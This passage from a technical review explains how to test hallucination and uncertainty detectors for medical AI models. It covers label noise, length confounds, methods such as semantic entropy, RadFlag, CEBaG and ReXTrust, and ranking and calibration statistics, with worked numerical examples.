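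These kappas are close to zero partly because the judges set different standards. If the two AI judges' rates applied to the same summaries, the highest possible kappa between them would be about 0.02. For the physicians and either AI judge, it would be between 0.15 and 0.19. The judges might therefore have ranked the summaries in a similar order but used different cutoffs, and kappa can't show whether they did.

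The physicians' rate also depends on their threshold for calling a summary "problematic". Each physician found only one of the 200 summaries fully trustworthy. If "problematic" had meant anything less than fully trustworthy, their rate would have been 99.5%, higher than Codex-GPT-5's.

The researchers measured ClinTrust's ranking quality with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct summary gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A summary counted as correct if the judge did not call it problematic. ClinTrust's AUROC was 0.846 with Codex-GPT-5's labels (95% interval 0.788 to 0.896) and 0.695 with the physicians' labels (0.619 to 0.768).

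ClinTrust still beat simpler scores, including token log-probability (0.583) and BERTScore (0.607). But a hospital relying only on the result with AI labels would expect much better performance than its physicians would observe.

### Planted and natural errors

Planted errors are useful for choosing a detector only if success on them predicts success on the mistakes models make naturally. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (BN, Shing and colleagues, 2025) tested this with clinician-patient conversations and the medical notes that summarise them.

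The researchers introduced errors by changing the conversations rather than the notes. Claude Sonnet 3.5 picked a number of facts from a note, such as knee pain, and rewrote the conversation to remove every mention of them. The note then contained exactly that many unsupported facts. Medical scribes checked all 570 rewritten conversations and corrected 428 lines.

To study natural errors, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 3.5, Mistral Large and two Llama 3.1 models (8B and 70B) write the notes. Clinical scribes marked each statement as a hallucination, an inference, a misunderstanding or free of factual error, and the researchers added up the counts for the first three.

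The table gives the Pearson correlation between each method's scores and the number of errors. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between two quantities is to a straight line. FENICE, SummaC-ZS and AlignScore are general-purpose methods for checking whether a source text supports a summary.

| Method | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.20 | 0.05 |
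| AlignScore | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Claude counts errors with one prompt | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Claude extracts facts from both texts and compares them | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude extracts facts, BioBERT compares them | 0.42 | 0.37 |

FENICE was the best method on planted errors but one of the weaker ones on natural errors, and its correlation was 0.01 on the most clinically serious of these. The methods that extract facts from both texts kept most of their performance on natural errors, but a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the number of such errors. The researchers reported absolute values of the correlations, so one as small as 0.10 does not show that a method's score moved in the right direction.

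One reason for the difference may be that the conversation no longer mentions the fact behind a planted error at all, while a natural error can be a small distortion of something the patient did say. The study also used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to help create the planted errors, write some of the natural ones and power the new detection methods, so the model's tendencies may have affected all three.

### Random labelling mistakes

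Every way of labelling outputs makes some mistakes. If the mistakes are random, their effect on AUROC follows a simple rule.

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021), in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*, describe a group with unreliable labels as a mixture of two true groups. In a test of a detector, the outputs labelled "wrong" are a mixture of wrong and correct outputs. Let PPV be the share of outputs labelled "wrong" that are wrong, and NPV the share of outputs labelled "correct" that are correct. Let *A* be the true AUROC. Assume that among the truly correct outputs, and separately among the truly wrong ones, the chance of a labelling mistake does not depend on the confidence score.

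Now draw one output labelled "correct" and one labelled "wrong" at random. There are four possibilities:

- Both labels are right, with probability PPV × NPV. The output labelled "correct" has the higher confidence with probability *A*.
- Only the "wrong" label is right, with probability PPV × (1 − NPV). Both outputs are wrong, so each is equally likely to have the higher confidence.
- Only the "correct" label is right, with probability (1 − PPV) × NPV. Both outputs are correct, so the chance is again one half.
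- Both labels are mistaken, with probability (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV). The outputs have swapped places, so the chance is 1 − *A*.

Adding the four cases and subtracting 0.5 gives

$$A_{\text{observed}} - 0.5 = (\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)\,(A - 0.5)$$

If PPV and NPV are both 0.9, the multiplier is 0.8. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 then appears to have an AUROC of 0.74 (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3).

The multiplier depends on both the labeller's quality and how common errors are. If a labeller recognises 90% of wrong outputs and 90% of correct ones, PPV and NPV are both 0.9 when half the outputs are wrong. When only a tenth are wrong, half of the "wrong" labels are mistakes, and the true 0.80 appears as about 0.65. The same detector, checked by the same labeller, would therefore seem to perform worse on a more accurate model.

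The safety judge's "unsafe" labels were right 15% of the time (PPV 0.15), and its "safe" labels were always right (NPV 1). If its mistakes were random, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as about 0.55, and a tester could easily discard a good detector.

Random mistakes in a set of labels shrink every detector's lead over guessing by the same proportion. They make small differences between detectors harder to see, but they don't favour one detector over another.

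ClinTrust's AUROC was further from 0.5 with Codex-GPT-5's labels than with the physicians' labels. It would have been closer to 0.5 if the AI labels were the physicians' labels with random mistakes added. A likely explanation is that ClinTrust and Codex-GPT-5 respond to some of the same features of a summary, and that physicians care less about those features. Random mistakes by the physicians could also have lowered the AUROC with their labels.

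### Mistakes that the label and the score share

Answer length is the clearest example of a factor that can affect both the label and the confidence score. The probability of a whole answer is a product of numbers below 1, so longer answers tend to get lower confidence. ROUGE-L penalises a long answer for every word that is not in a short reference. A long correct answer can therefore get both low confidence and a "wrong" label, which the test counts as a success for the detector.

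The effect can be large. For example, a test set might have 50 short answers and 50 long ones, with 25 correct in each group. A score that gives every short answer more confidence than every long one has a true AUROC of 0.5 on this set. If the metric labels all the short answers correctly but marks 20 of the 25 correct long answers as wrong, the observed AUROC rises to 0.74, the same as the good detector's when the mistakes were random.

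*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) reports this effect in general question answering. It compares eight uncertainty scores under seven ways of labelling answers, across four datasets and four models. The best-performing scores changed with the labelling method. Answer length alone competed well with the other scores when the labels came from word overlap or similarity of meaning, but it came last when a language model judged the answers. Of the labelling methods, language-model judges agreed best with human labels on a set of 450 answers.

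*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how much a detector's apparent skill can depend on ROUGE. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer general-knowledge questions, then tested six detectors with labels from ROUGE-L and again with labels from GPT-4o-mini. One detector used perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to its own words. For Mistral on one dataset, switching from ROUGE-L to GPT-4o-mini labels lowered this detector's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, dividing the difference by the lower figure. Relative to 0.5, the AUROC of guessing, the detector lost about three-quarters of its apparent skill.

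Other results changed less, and some rose, so ROUGE does not inflate every result. Averaged over three datasets, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral but rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama. The score for perplexity also rose slightly for Llama.

The GPT-4o-mini labels are imperfect too. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, and their labels agreed much better with GPT-4o-mini (0.72) than with ROUGE (0.14). However, the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so neither figure measures agreement on an ordinary sample.

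To isolate the effect of length, the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any information. With ROUGE labels, four repetitions raised the AUROC on one dataset from 0.852 to 0.964. But wrong answers also tended to be longer when GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, and the average length of repeated answers reached an AUROC of about 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. A confidence score that follows length may therefore detect some real errors, which makes it harder to remove the spurious part of its AUROC.

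Language-model judges reduce the problem with length but can introduce others. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model to compute the confidence score and judge the answers could inflate the result, because its mistakes would affect both. Different models could also inflate the result if both rate certain words or writing styles more highly.

A tester can look for shared mistakes by asking clinicians to label outputs from both ends of the confidence ranking, without showing them the scores. For example, if the clinicians find 50 correct answers at each end, but the metric marked 2 of them wrong at the high-confidence end and 20 at the low-confidence end, the metric's mistakes depend on confidence. The formula for random errors then does not apply, and the tester should recalculate the AUROC with the clinicians' labels.

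## Computing a confidence score

Once the labels are reliable, the tester needs confidence scores to compare with them. Which scores the tester can compute depends on their access to the model. *ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and Rajpurkar, 2024) sorts detectors by the access they require. Black-box methods need only the model's text, gray-box methods also need its token probabilities, and white-box methods need its weights and internal activity. A hospital using a report-writing system through a vendor's interface may get only the text, which rules out several of the methods below.

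### Token probability and entropy

The scores that require the least computation use the token probabilities that the model already produces as it generates text. In the earlier example, the four tokens of "No pleural effusion." had probabilities of 0.70, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.95. Their product is 0.59, but a product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so most scores use an average (here 0.89) or an extreme value instead.

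Liao and colleagues describe a score called MaxProb as the highest token probability in an answer. In the example, this is 0.99, which is not very informative because almost every answer contains a predictable token. The lowest probability, 0.70, belongs to the word that carries the medical content. A related score, the largest negative log probability, is based on this lowest value instead.

Entropy uses the whole list of tokens that the model could have written at a position, as well as the one it chose:

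$$H_j = -\sum_w p_j(w)\,\ln p_j(w)$$

Here *p_j(w)* is the probability of token *w* at position *j*. If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.70 and "Small" 0.30, the entropy is 0.61. If it gives "No" 0.70 and ten other tokens 0.03 each, the entropy is 1.30, although "No" is equally probable in both cases. Detectors use the mean or maximum entropy over the answer's tokens.

These scores need token probabilities but no extra generations. They are based on the assumption that a model spreads its probability more widely when it is about to make a mistake. But a model also spreads probability over different ways of saying the same thing. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the likely reason why entropy failed to pick out bad radiology reports in its tests.

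### Stated confidence

Another method is to ask the model, in a second prompt after its answer, to state its confidence as a number, such as 80%. This requires one extra short reply and works through any text interface. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as a baseline for scoring individual sentences and claims in long texts.

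The method assumes that the model can assess its own answer and that the number it writes reflects that assessment. However, the model generates the number like any other text, and the number need not match the token probabilities of the original answer.

A variant called P(True) uses a token probability instead of a written number. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a prompt that shows the model its main answer, alternatives it has brainstormed, and a few solved examples. The score is the probability that the model gives to "True" as the next token, so this variant needs access to token probabilities.

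Both versions require a model that can follow a new instruction. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that self-evaluation did not work with the available report-writing models, so they left it out of their comparison in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*.

### Agreement among repeated samples

If a model writes the same finding every time it sees an X-ray, it is presumably more confident in that finding than in one it writes only occasionally. RadFlag turns this idea into a score for each sentence:

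1. The model writes one report at low temperature. This is the report to be checked.
2. It writes ten more reports about the same image at a higher temperature.
3. GPT-4 decides whether each of the ten supports a given sentence completely, partially or not at all.
4. The score is the number of reports that support the sentence completely or partially.

RadFlag flags a sentence if its score is below a cutoff, and it can flag a whole report based on the number of flagged sentences. The sentence cutoff was 6 for the model MedVersa and 4 for RaDialog. The two models' scores are not directly comparable because Zhang and colleagues also chose a different sampling temperature for each, 0.5 for MedVersa and 5.0 for RaDialog.

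Because radiologists often leave normal findings unstated, GPT-4 counts a sampled report as supporting "There is no pneumothorax" unless the report mentions a pneumothorax. A false normal statement therefore keeps a high score, and RadFlag misses it, when most of the samples also omit the disease.

The second rule lets GPT-4 count a sample as support for a sentence even if the two differ in details such as size or side. Suppose the sentence is "small left pleural effusion". Four samples agree, two describe a moderate left effusion, one describes a small right effusion, and three report no effusion. GPT-4 can count the first seven as support, so the sentence passes MedVersa's cutoff. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because models often get small details wrong at high temperature. But the researchers count partial agreement as an error when they label sentences against the radiologist's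 report. RadFlag can thus give high confidence to a sentence that is labeled an error because it has the wrong size or side.

Zhang and colleagues state that the method assumes the model is more confident when it is correct. They suggest that future work should test this for each model.

### Semantic entropy

To compute semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues usually take ten answers to a question. An entailment model, which judges whether one sentence implies another, then compares them. Two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other. The score is the entropy over the clusters:

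$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

*P(c)* is the probability of cluster *c*, the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it. A version called discrete semantic entropy uses the share of answers in each cluster instead, so it needs only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

Suppose the question is "Where is the opacity?" and six of the ten answers mean the left lower lobe, three the left upper lobe and one the right lower lobe. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If all ten answers had different meanings, the entropy would be about 2.30. If all ten meant the left lower lobe, it would be 0, whether or not the opacity was there.

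Semantic entropy can therefore detect only what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If training had taught the model to give the wrong target every time, the entropy would be 0.

Entropy is also computed for the question as a whole, so the score is the same whichever answer the clinician sees. In the 6–3–1 example, it is 0.90 for both the majority answer and the answer that appeared once. Counting agreement, as RadFlag does, would give them scores of 6 out of 10 and 1 out of 10.

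Clustering can also go wrong by separating answers that don't contradict each other, which raises the entropy. "An opacity in the left lower lobe" implies "an opacity in the left lung", but not the reverse, so the two answers go into separate clusters. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar case, in which some answers included only a year and others the full date.

### Adding a distorted image

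A vision-language model may give the same answer to a question whatever the image shows, because that answer was common in its training text. Its semantic entropy will then be low for the wrong reason. Liao and colleagues designed VASE, or vision-amplified semantic entropy, to address this problem. Their later method, UniVRSE, extends the same approach to reports.

For a question about an image, UniVRSE takes ten answers using mildly altered copies of the image, which it may crop, rotate by up to 10 degrees, shift, or make brighter or darker. It takes ten more using a copy with enough noise to hide fine detail. An entailment model clusters both sets of answers by meaning, which gives two distributions over the same clusters, *P* for the original image and *P′* for the noisy one. UniVRSE then amplifies the difference between them:

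$$P_{\text{contrast}} = \text{softmax}\big((1+\lambda)P - \lambda P'\big)$$

Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. λ sets the strength of the contrast, and Liao and colleagues use λ = 1. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the resulting shares. They reason that an answer that loses probability when the image gets worse must depend on the image, so the formula gives it more weight. An answer whose probability stays the same likely comes from language habits.

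The table applies the formula to some invented splits of ten answers, using shares of answers as probabilities.

| Answers with the original image | Answers with the noisy image | Semantic entropy | Entropy after the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 4 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 10, 0 | 9, 1 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows work as intended, since uncertainty is lower when the noise changes the answers. The next two rows also work as intended. In the last row, the model gives the same answer twenty times, with and without a usable image. This strongly suggests a language habit, yet the answer gets the most confident score because softmax assigns all the probability to the only meaning present. The contrast can therefore expose a language habit only if at least one answer departs from it.

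The noisy image also has to approximate having no visual information. A meta-reviewer of the VASE paper pointed out that a good image encoder should ignore weak disturbances, so a small change in the answers doesn't prove that the model is relying on language. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of disturbing the images on four open models of 4 to 7 billion parameters. The log probabilities with real and disturbed images had correlations of 0.94 to 0.999. The disturbances were rotation, cropping and blur. UniVRSE uses rotation and cropping only as mild alterations, so the correlations may be lower with its noisy images.

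### CEBaG

Asadi and colleagues remove the image altogether. Their method, CEBaG, also avoids repeated sampling. The model writes one answer, and then the software runs it twice more over that fixed answer, with and without the image, to read off the token probabilities. The uncertainty score is

$$\text{CEBaG} = \sigma\left(1 + \frac{|G|}{L}\right), \qquad G = \ln P(r \mid x_v, x_q) - \ln P(r \mid x_q)$$

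where *r* is the answer, *x_v* the image, *x_q* the question and *L* the number of tokens. σ is the standard deviation of the tokens' log probabilities when the image is present. *G* is the amount by which the image raises or lowers the log probability of the whole answer.

For "No pleural effusion.", σ is about 0.135. Suppose that without the image the first token's probability is 0.40 instead of 0.70 and the others stay the same. Then *G* is ln(0.70/0.40) = 0.56, or 0.14 per token, and the score is 0.154. If the image made no difference, the score would be 0.135. If it raised the first token's probability from 0.05 to 0.70, the score would be 0.224.

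Using σ assumes that wrong answers mix high-probability function words with low-probability content words. It misses answers in which the model is equally unsure of every token, because σ is 0 whether all the tokens have a probability of 0.5 or 0.99. σ is also 0 for a one-token answer such as "Yes", unless the software counts the marker that ends the answer. A tester should check how the software treats one-token answers before using CEBaG on yes/no questions.

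### What a strong image effect means

A strong image influence lowers the uncertainty score in VASE, where it shows that the answer is grounded in the image, but raises the score in CEBaG. Asadi and colleagues describe wrong answers as only weakly sensitive to the image, which fits VASE's approach, yet for a given σ their CEBaG formula gives the lowest uncertainty when the image has no effect. They argue that a large image effect combined with a large σ means the image conflicts with what the model would otherwise predict.

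Both methods can work because they measure different things. VASE measures how probability is spread across the possible answers to one question, while CEBaG measures how far one chosen answer moves. Which reading fits could depend on the mix of patients.

A model may assign a high probability to stock normal answers such as "no acute disease" whatever the image shows, and these answers are usually right if most patients are healthy. "Left apical pneumothorax" has a tiny probability without the image, so the model will write it only if the image raises that probability a lot. If the model also makes many mistakes on rare findings, large image effects will be associated with errors, as CEBaG assumes. Among patients who do have disease, however, the stock normal answer is wrong, and the image has barely changed its probability. In that group, small effects are associated with errors, as the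 reasoning behind VASE suggests.

The two readings cannot both be true for the same patients and the same measure of image effect. Asadi and colleagues' results suggest that neither is true in every case. When they used the image effect alone as an uncertainty score, its average AUROC was 0.59, so larger effects were only weakly associated with errors. They also used the test labels to choose the sign and weight of the image term separately for each model and dataset, and the best weight ranged from −5 to +2.75.

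*VIHD* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the calculation to each question. It hides the 10% of image tokens that get the most attention and generates a second set of answers. If the two answer distributions are dissimilar, it subtracts one from the other, as VASE does. If they are very similar, it averages them, on the grounds that some questions, such as what type of scan this is, don't depend on fine detail, so a weak image effect isn't always a bad sign. In practice, switching to averaging changes little, because subtracting and averaging give the same result when the distributions are identical and similar results when they are close.

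A tester can examine the conflict by checking whether accuracy rises or falls with *G*, separately for normal and abnormal cases. The tester should keep the sign of *G*, because CEBaG's formula treats an image that makes the answer more likely the same as one that makes it less likely.

### Scoring long text

A report needs a score for each statement, or a single score that covers all of them. Bouchard and colleagues describe the usual process as splitting the text into sentences or claims, scoring each one, and combining the scores if the user wants a single number.

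One way to score a claim is to compare it with whole resampled texts:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_e(y_j, s)$$

Here *p_e* is an entailment model's probability that the sampled text *y_j* implies the claim *s*, and *m* is the number of samples. The method is similar to RadFlag, but it scores claims instead of sentences and uses probabilities instead of GPT-4's verdicts. With ten samples, it takes eleven extra generations per text, ten for the samples and one to split the text into claims.

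The other way is to have a language model write questions to which each claim would be the answer. Farquhar and colleagues introduced this method for biographies written by GPT-4. GPT-4 answers each question three more times, and the score is the average semantic entropy over the questions, with the original claim included among the answers. They used questions because resampling the next sentence could change the topic, for example from the person's family to their profession.

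UniVRSE uses the same idea for radiology reports. DeepSeek-V3 splits the report into atomic claims and writes a question for each. The vision-language model then answers every question ten times with the original image and ten times with the noisy one, so a report with 25 claims requires 500 short answers.

UniVRSE's formula uses only the new answers, while Farquhar and colleagues' version also counts the original claim. Suppose a report says there is an effusion, but when asked three times, the model answers each time that there is none. UniVRSE's entropy is 0, so the claim gets full confidence even though the model contradicted it every time. Farquhar and colleagues' version would count three answers against the claim and one for it, giving an entropy of 0.56. A tester could fix UniVRSE's formula by also checking whether the new answers agree with the claim.

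A question generated from a claim can be too open or can give away the answer. "There is a nodule in the right upper lobe" could become "What is in the right upper lobe?", which may have several correct answers, so variation would not indicate an error. It could also become "Is there a nodule in the right upper lobe?", which suggests the answer. Bouchard and colleagues tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on two general-knowledge datasets. The best question-based score reached AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.65, compared with 0.67 to 0.79 for comparing claims with whole texts. They describe the same dilemma for biographies and consider it one reason for these results. Questions about a particular image may work better, but a tester should compare them with the simpler method.

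Bouchard and colleagues found that a plain average was usually the best way to combine the claim scores. The lowest claim score alone tracked a text's overall accuracy less well, but a hospital might still prefer it, since one dangerous error can matter more than the average.

VRO-GREEN, by Wang and colleagues, scores a whole report without splitting it. VRO stands for "variation ratio for original prediction". The model writes the original report and ten samples, and GREEN grades the original against each sample as if the sample were the radiologist's reference:

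$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1 - \text{GREEN}(\hat r, \tilde r_t)\big)$$

Here *r̂* is the original report, *r̃_t* is a sample, and *T* is 10. The method needs only text from the report-writing model. It makes ten comparisons, many fewer than comparing every pair of reports would take.

VRO-GREEN can detect some omissions that methods checking only the claims in a report would miss. GREEN counts missing findings, so uncertainty rises if the samples mention a nodule that the original report leaves out. If every sample leaves it out too, the omission goes undetected. VRO-GREEN also shares GREEN's faults, such as its tendency to score longer reports higher. If a test also uses GREEN to produce the labels, GREEN's errors can affect both the uncertainty scores and the labels they are compared with.

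For single sentences, Wang and colleagues instead use RadGraph to measure the share of a sentence's labelled entities that are absent from each sample, and then average over the samples. This method handles contradictions poorly. For example, "Small left pleural effusion" has four entities, and a sample that says "No left pleural effusion" still matches two of them, "left" and "pleural", so the sentence gets half credit even though the sample contradicts it.

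### Detectors trained on hidden states

The methods described so far use a fixed formula, whereas ReXTrust learns from examples of right and wrong findings. Its input is the model's hidden states, the numbers that each layer computes for every token. Hardy and colleagues took them from layer 16 of MedVersa, which produces 4,096 numbers per token. For each finding in a report, a small network weighs the tokens against one another, averages the result and outputs a hallucination risk score between 0 and 1.

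GPT-4o labeled each finding by comparing it with the radiologist's report, and any finding the report did not fully support counted as a hallucination. The training data came from 231 patients with 1,923 imaging studies, and the researchers kept another 58 patients for testing. They balanced the numbers of right and wrong findings during training, so the scores need to be recalibrated before 0.8 means an 80% chance of error at the usual error rate.

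ReXTrust needs no repeated reports, so it takes little compute to run once trained. But it needs labelled reports and full access to the report-writing model, and it must be retrained for each such model. It relies on hidden states containing signs of error that remain the same in new patients. Farquhar and colleagues found that a simpler detector of this kind performed worse when its training questions differed from the test questions.

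A trained detector might also succeed by learning which kinds of findings the model usually gets wrong. If MedVersa often invents rib fractures, giving every rib fracture a high score will improve the ranking but won't help a radiologist tell a real fracture from an invented one. Training a second detector on the words alone would show how much the hidden states add.

The table compares what the methods require. The number of extra generations excludes the output being checked and is based on ten samples per image for methods that use sampling.

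| Method | Access | Extra generations | Other models needed | Unit scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Token probabilities | None | None | Answer or part of it |
| Stated confidence | Text | One short reply | None | Answer or claim |
| RadFlag | Text and temperature setting | 10 | GPT-4 | Sentence or report |
| Semantic entropy | Text or token probabilities | 10 | Entailment model | Question |
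| VASE | Token probabilities | 20 | Entailment model | Question |
| UniVRSE for reports | Token probabilities | 20 per claim | DeepSeek-V3 and entailment model | Question written from a claim |
| VIHD | Attention inside the model | 20 | Entailment model | Question |
| CEBaG | Token probabilities with and without the image | None, but two scoring passes | None | Answer |
| ReXTrust | Hidden states | None | Trained classifier | Finding |
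| VRO-GREEN | Text | 10 | GREEN | Report |

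## Measuring whether the most confident outputs are the most accurate

With a label and a confidence score for every output, a tester can calculate how closely the two are related. Researchers use many statistics for this, which can rank detectors differently because they measure different things. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) groups them by purpose, including ranking, calibration and correlation. The table lists those that matter most in medical tests.

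| Statistic | Question | Better value |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How often does a correct output get more confidence than a wrong one? | Higher |
| Area under the accuracy-coverage curve | How accurate are the most confident outputs, averaged over every number a hospital might keep? | Higher |
| AUG | How high are the GREEN scores of the most confident outputs? | Higher |
| AUA | How large is the hallucinated share of the most confident outputs? | Lower |
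| Correlation | How closely do confidence and quality rise together? | Higher |
| Rank-calibration error | Does average quality rise with every step up in confidence? | Lower |
| Expected and adaptive calibration error | How far are the stated confidences from the actual accuracy? | Lower |

### Ten ranked answers

A small example shows how the first two work. A model answers ten questions, and a detector ranks the answers from most to least confident. With 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ranking is

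1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.

Five correct and five wrong answers make 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answers ranked first and second are above all five wrong ones, those ranked fourth and fifth are above four each, and the one ranked seventh is above three. The correct answer therefore ranks higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84.

The accuracy-coverage curve shows how accurate the remaining answers are when the hospital withholds the least confident ones. Coverage is the share of answers it keeps. Accuracy among the top one, top two and so on up to all ten is 1, 1, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80, 0.67, 0.71, 0.63, 0.56 and 0.50. Their average, 0.728, is the area under the curve. A random order would give 0.5 on average. A perfect order would give 0.823, which is below 1 because the larger groups have to include wrong answers. Many papers, including *A Novel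 Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024), use the error rate instead of accuracy and call the result a risk-coverage curve. Its area here is 1 − 0.728 = 0.272.

AUROC weights every pair equally, but the area gives much more weight to the top of the ranking. Swapping the second and third answers lowers AUROC to 0.80 and the area to 0.678. Swapping the seventh and eighth instead also lowers AUROC to 0.80, but the area only to 0.714.

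Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive. They propose dividing the number of wrong answers kept by the total number of answers instead of the number kept. That fraction averages 0.19 for the ranking above, and either swap raises the average to 0.20. Their statistic substantially changed the order of the 13 confidence scores they compared on five of the six datasets.

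A hospital that plans to relax its checks on only the most confident outputs may want errors among those outputs to count more. If so, accuracy at the planned coverage, meaning the share of outputs that would get lighter checks, is a more direct measure than any average across all coverage levels.

### AUG and AUA

AUG uses GREEN scores instead of marking answers right or wrong. Liao and colleagues used it to test VASE. They calculated the mean GREEN score of the top 1% most confident answers, then the top 2%, and so on up to 100%, and averaged those means. In their later work on UniVRSE, they did the same with the hallucinated share measured by ALFA and called the result AUA, the area under the ALFA curve.

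Unlike either area, AUROC needs a rule for turning a graded score into "correct" or "wrong", and the choice of rule can change which detector scores best. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, using GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to general-knowledge questions, graded with ROUGE-L. A score based on the answer's probability looked worse than the others when the cutoff for a correct answer was below 0.2, but it was the best when the cutoff was above 0.8.

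AUA and AUROC can also disagree on the same answers. For MedGemma-4B on SLAKE, Liao and colleagues report a higher AUROC for UniVRSE than for RadFlag (69.6% against 67.4%), but a better AUA for RadFlag (16.9% against 17.7%). Both the heavy weight on the top answers and the use of graded labels could produce such a reversal.

### Models with different accuracy

A weaker model answers ten questions and gets only two right. Its ranking is

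1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

One correct answer ranks above eight wrong ones and the other above six, so AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875, which is higher than the first model's 0.84. But the area under the accuracy-coverage curve is only 0.402, compared with 0.728 for the first model, and only two of the five most confident answers are correct, compared with four.

The area is lower because the weaker model has fewer correct answers to put at the top. A random order would give the weaker model an area of 0.2, and a perfect order would give it 0.486. The stronger model's ranking gains 0.228 over random order out of a possible 0.323, and the weaker model's gains 0.202 out of a possible 0.286. Both are about 71% of the possible gain. Comparing the areas of models with different accuracy therefore requires at least the random-order value for each.

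In published results on IU-Xray reports, the UniVRSE detector had an AUROC of 78.1% with LLaVA-Med-7B and 63.1% with MedGemma-4B. Its AUA was 89.0% with LLaVA-Med and 12.4% with MedGemma. The detector ranked LLaVA-Med's claims better, but nearly all of those claims were wrong, so even the most confident ones were mostly hallucinated.

Liao and colleagues report that 71.6% of LLaVA-Med's claims on this dataset were hallucinated, which would make an AUA of 89.0% worse than random order. That is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 78.1%. The AUA calculation probably leaves out extraneous claims. Among matched and hallucinated claims alone, about 96% of LLaVA-Med's and about 17% of MedGemma's were hallucinated. With these rates as baselines, both AUA values are better than random order, which is consistent with the AUROCs.

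Traub and colleagues cite findings that the area still depends on the model's accuracy after subtracting the value for a perfect order. Scaling the result, as in the 71% above, also does not remove the extra weight on the top answers.

Researchers disagree about whether a good statistic should depend on the model's accuracy. Traub and colleagues think it should, and criticise AUROC for ignoring accuracy, because the aim is to prevent undetected errors and a more accurate model also does that. Huang and colleagues want to judge the confidence score by itself, since people may later use it with another model. They note that if every answer is good, any score will have a high area, even if it ranks the answers poorly. The first approach suits a hospital choosing between complete systems, while the second suits a researcher choosing between detectors. When all the detectors score the same outputs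 from one model, they share the same baseline, so a tester can compare them directly using either kind of statistic.

### Correlation and rank calibration

When outputs are graded on a scale, a tester can correlate the grades with the confidence scores. Wang and colleagues use Pearson correlation for radiology reports because a long report is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. They correlate uncertainty with GREEN scores, which are higher for more accurate reports, so a good detector has a strongly negative correlation.

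Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it doesn't require a linear relationship. Kendall's tau is closely related to AUROC. According to *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), a similar pairwise correlation called gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1. For the first ten answers, gamma is 0.68, which is the 21 pairs in the right order minus the 4 in the wrong order, divided by 25.

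Rank-calibration error, which Huang and colleagues introduced, measures whether average quality rises steadily with confidence. The tester sorts the outputs by confidence and divides them into *B* bins of equal size. For each bin *b*, let *c_b* be the share of the other bins with equal or higher confidence, and *a_b* the share with equal or higher average quality. The error is

$$\text{RCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} |a_b - c_b|$$

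Grouping the first ten answers in pairs gives five bins with accuracies of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first, fourth and fifth bins have the same position whether ranked by confidence or by accuracy. Of the four other bins, one is above the second bin in confidence, but three have equal or higher accuracy, a difference of 2/4. The third bin has a difference of 1/4. The error is the mean of the five differences, (0.50 + 0.25)/5 = 0.15.

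The method works with any range of scores and needs no cut-off for correctness. In theory, a score unrelated to quality has an error of 0.5. In a real sample, chance differences put the bins in a random order instead of leaving them tied, so the error for such a score averages about 0.35 with the 20 bins that Wang and colleagues use.

A confidence score can have a low rank-calibration error and still be of little use. If accuracy rises steadily from 50% in the least confident bin to 52% in the most confident, the error is 0, but a hospital would gain almost nothing from the ranking. Testers who report this statistic should also show the accuracy of each bin.

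### Calibration error

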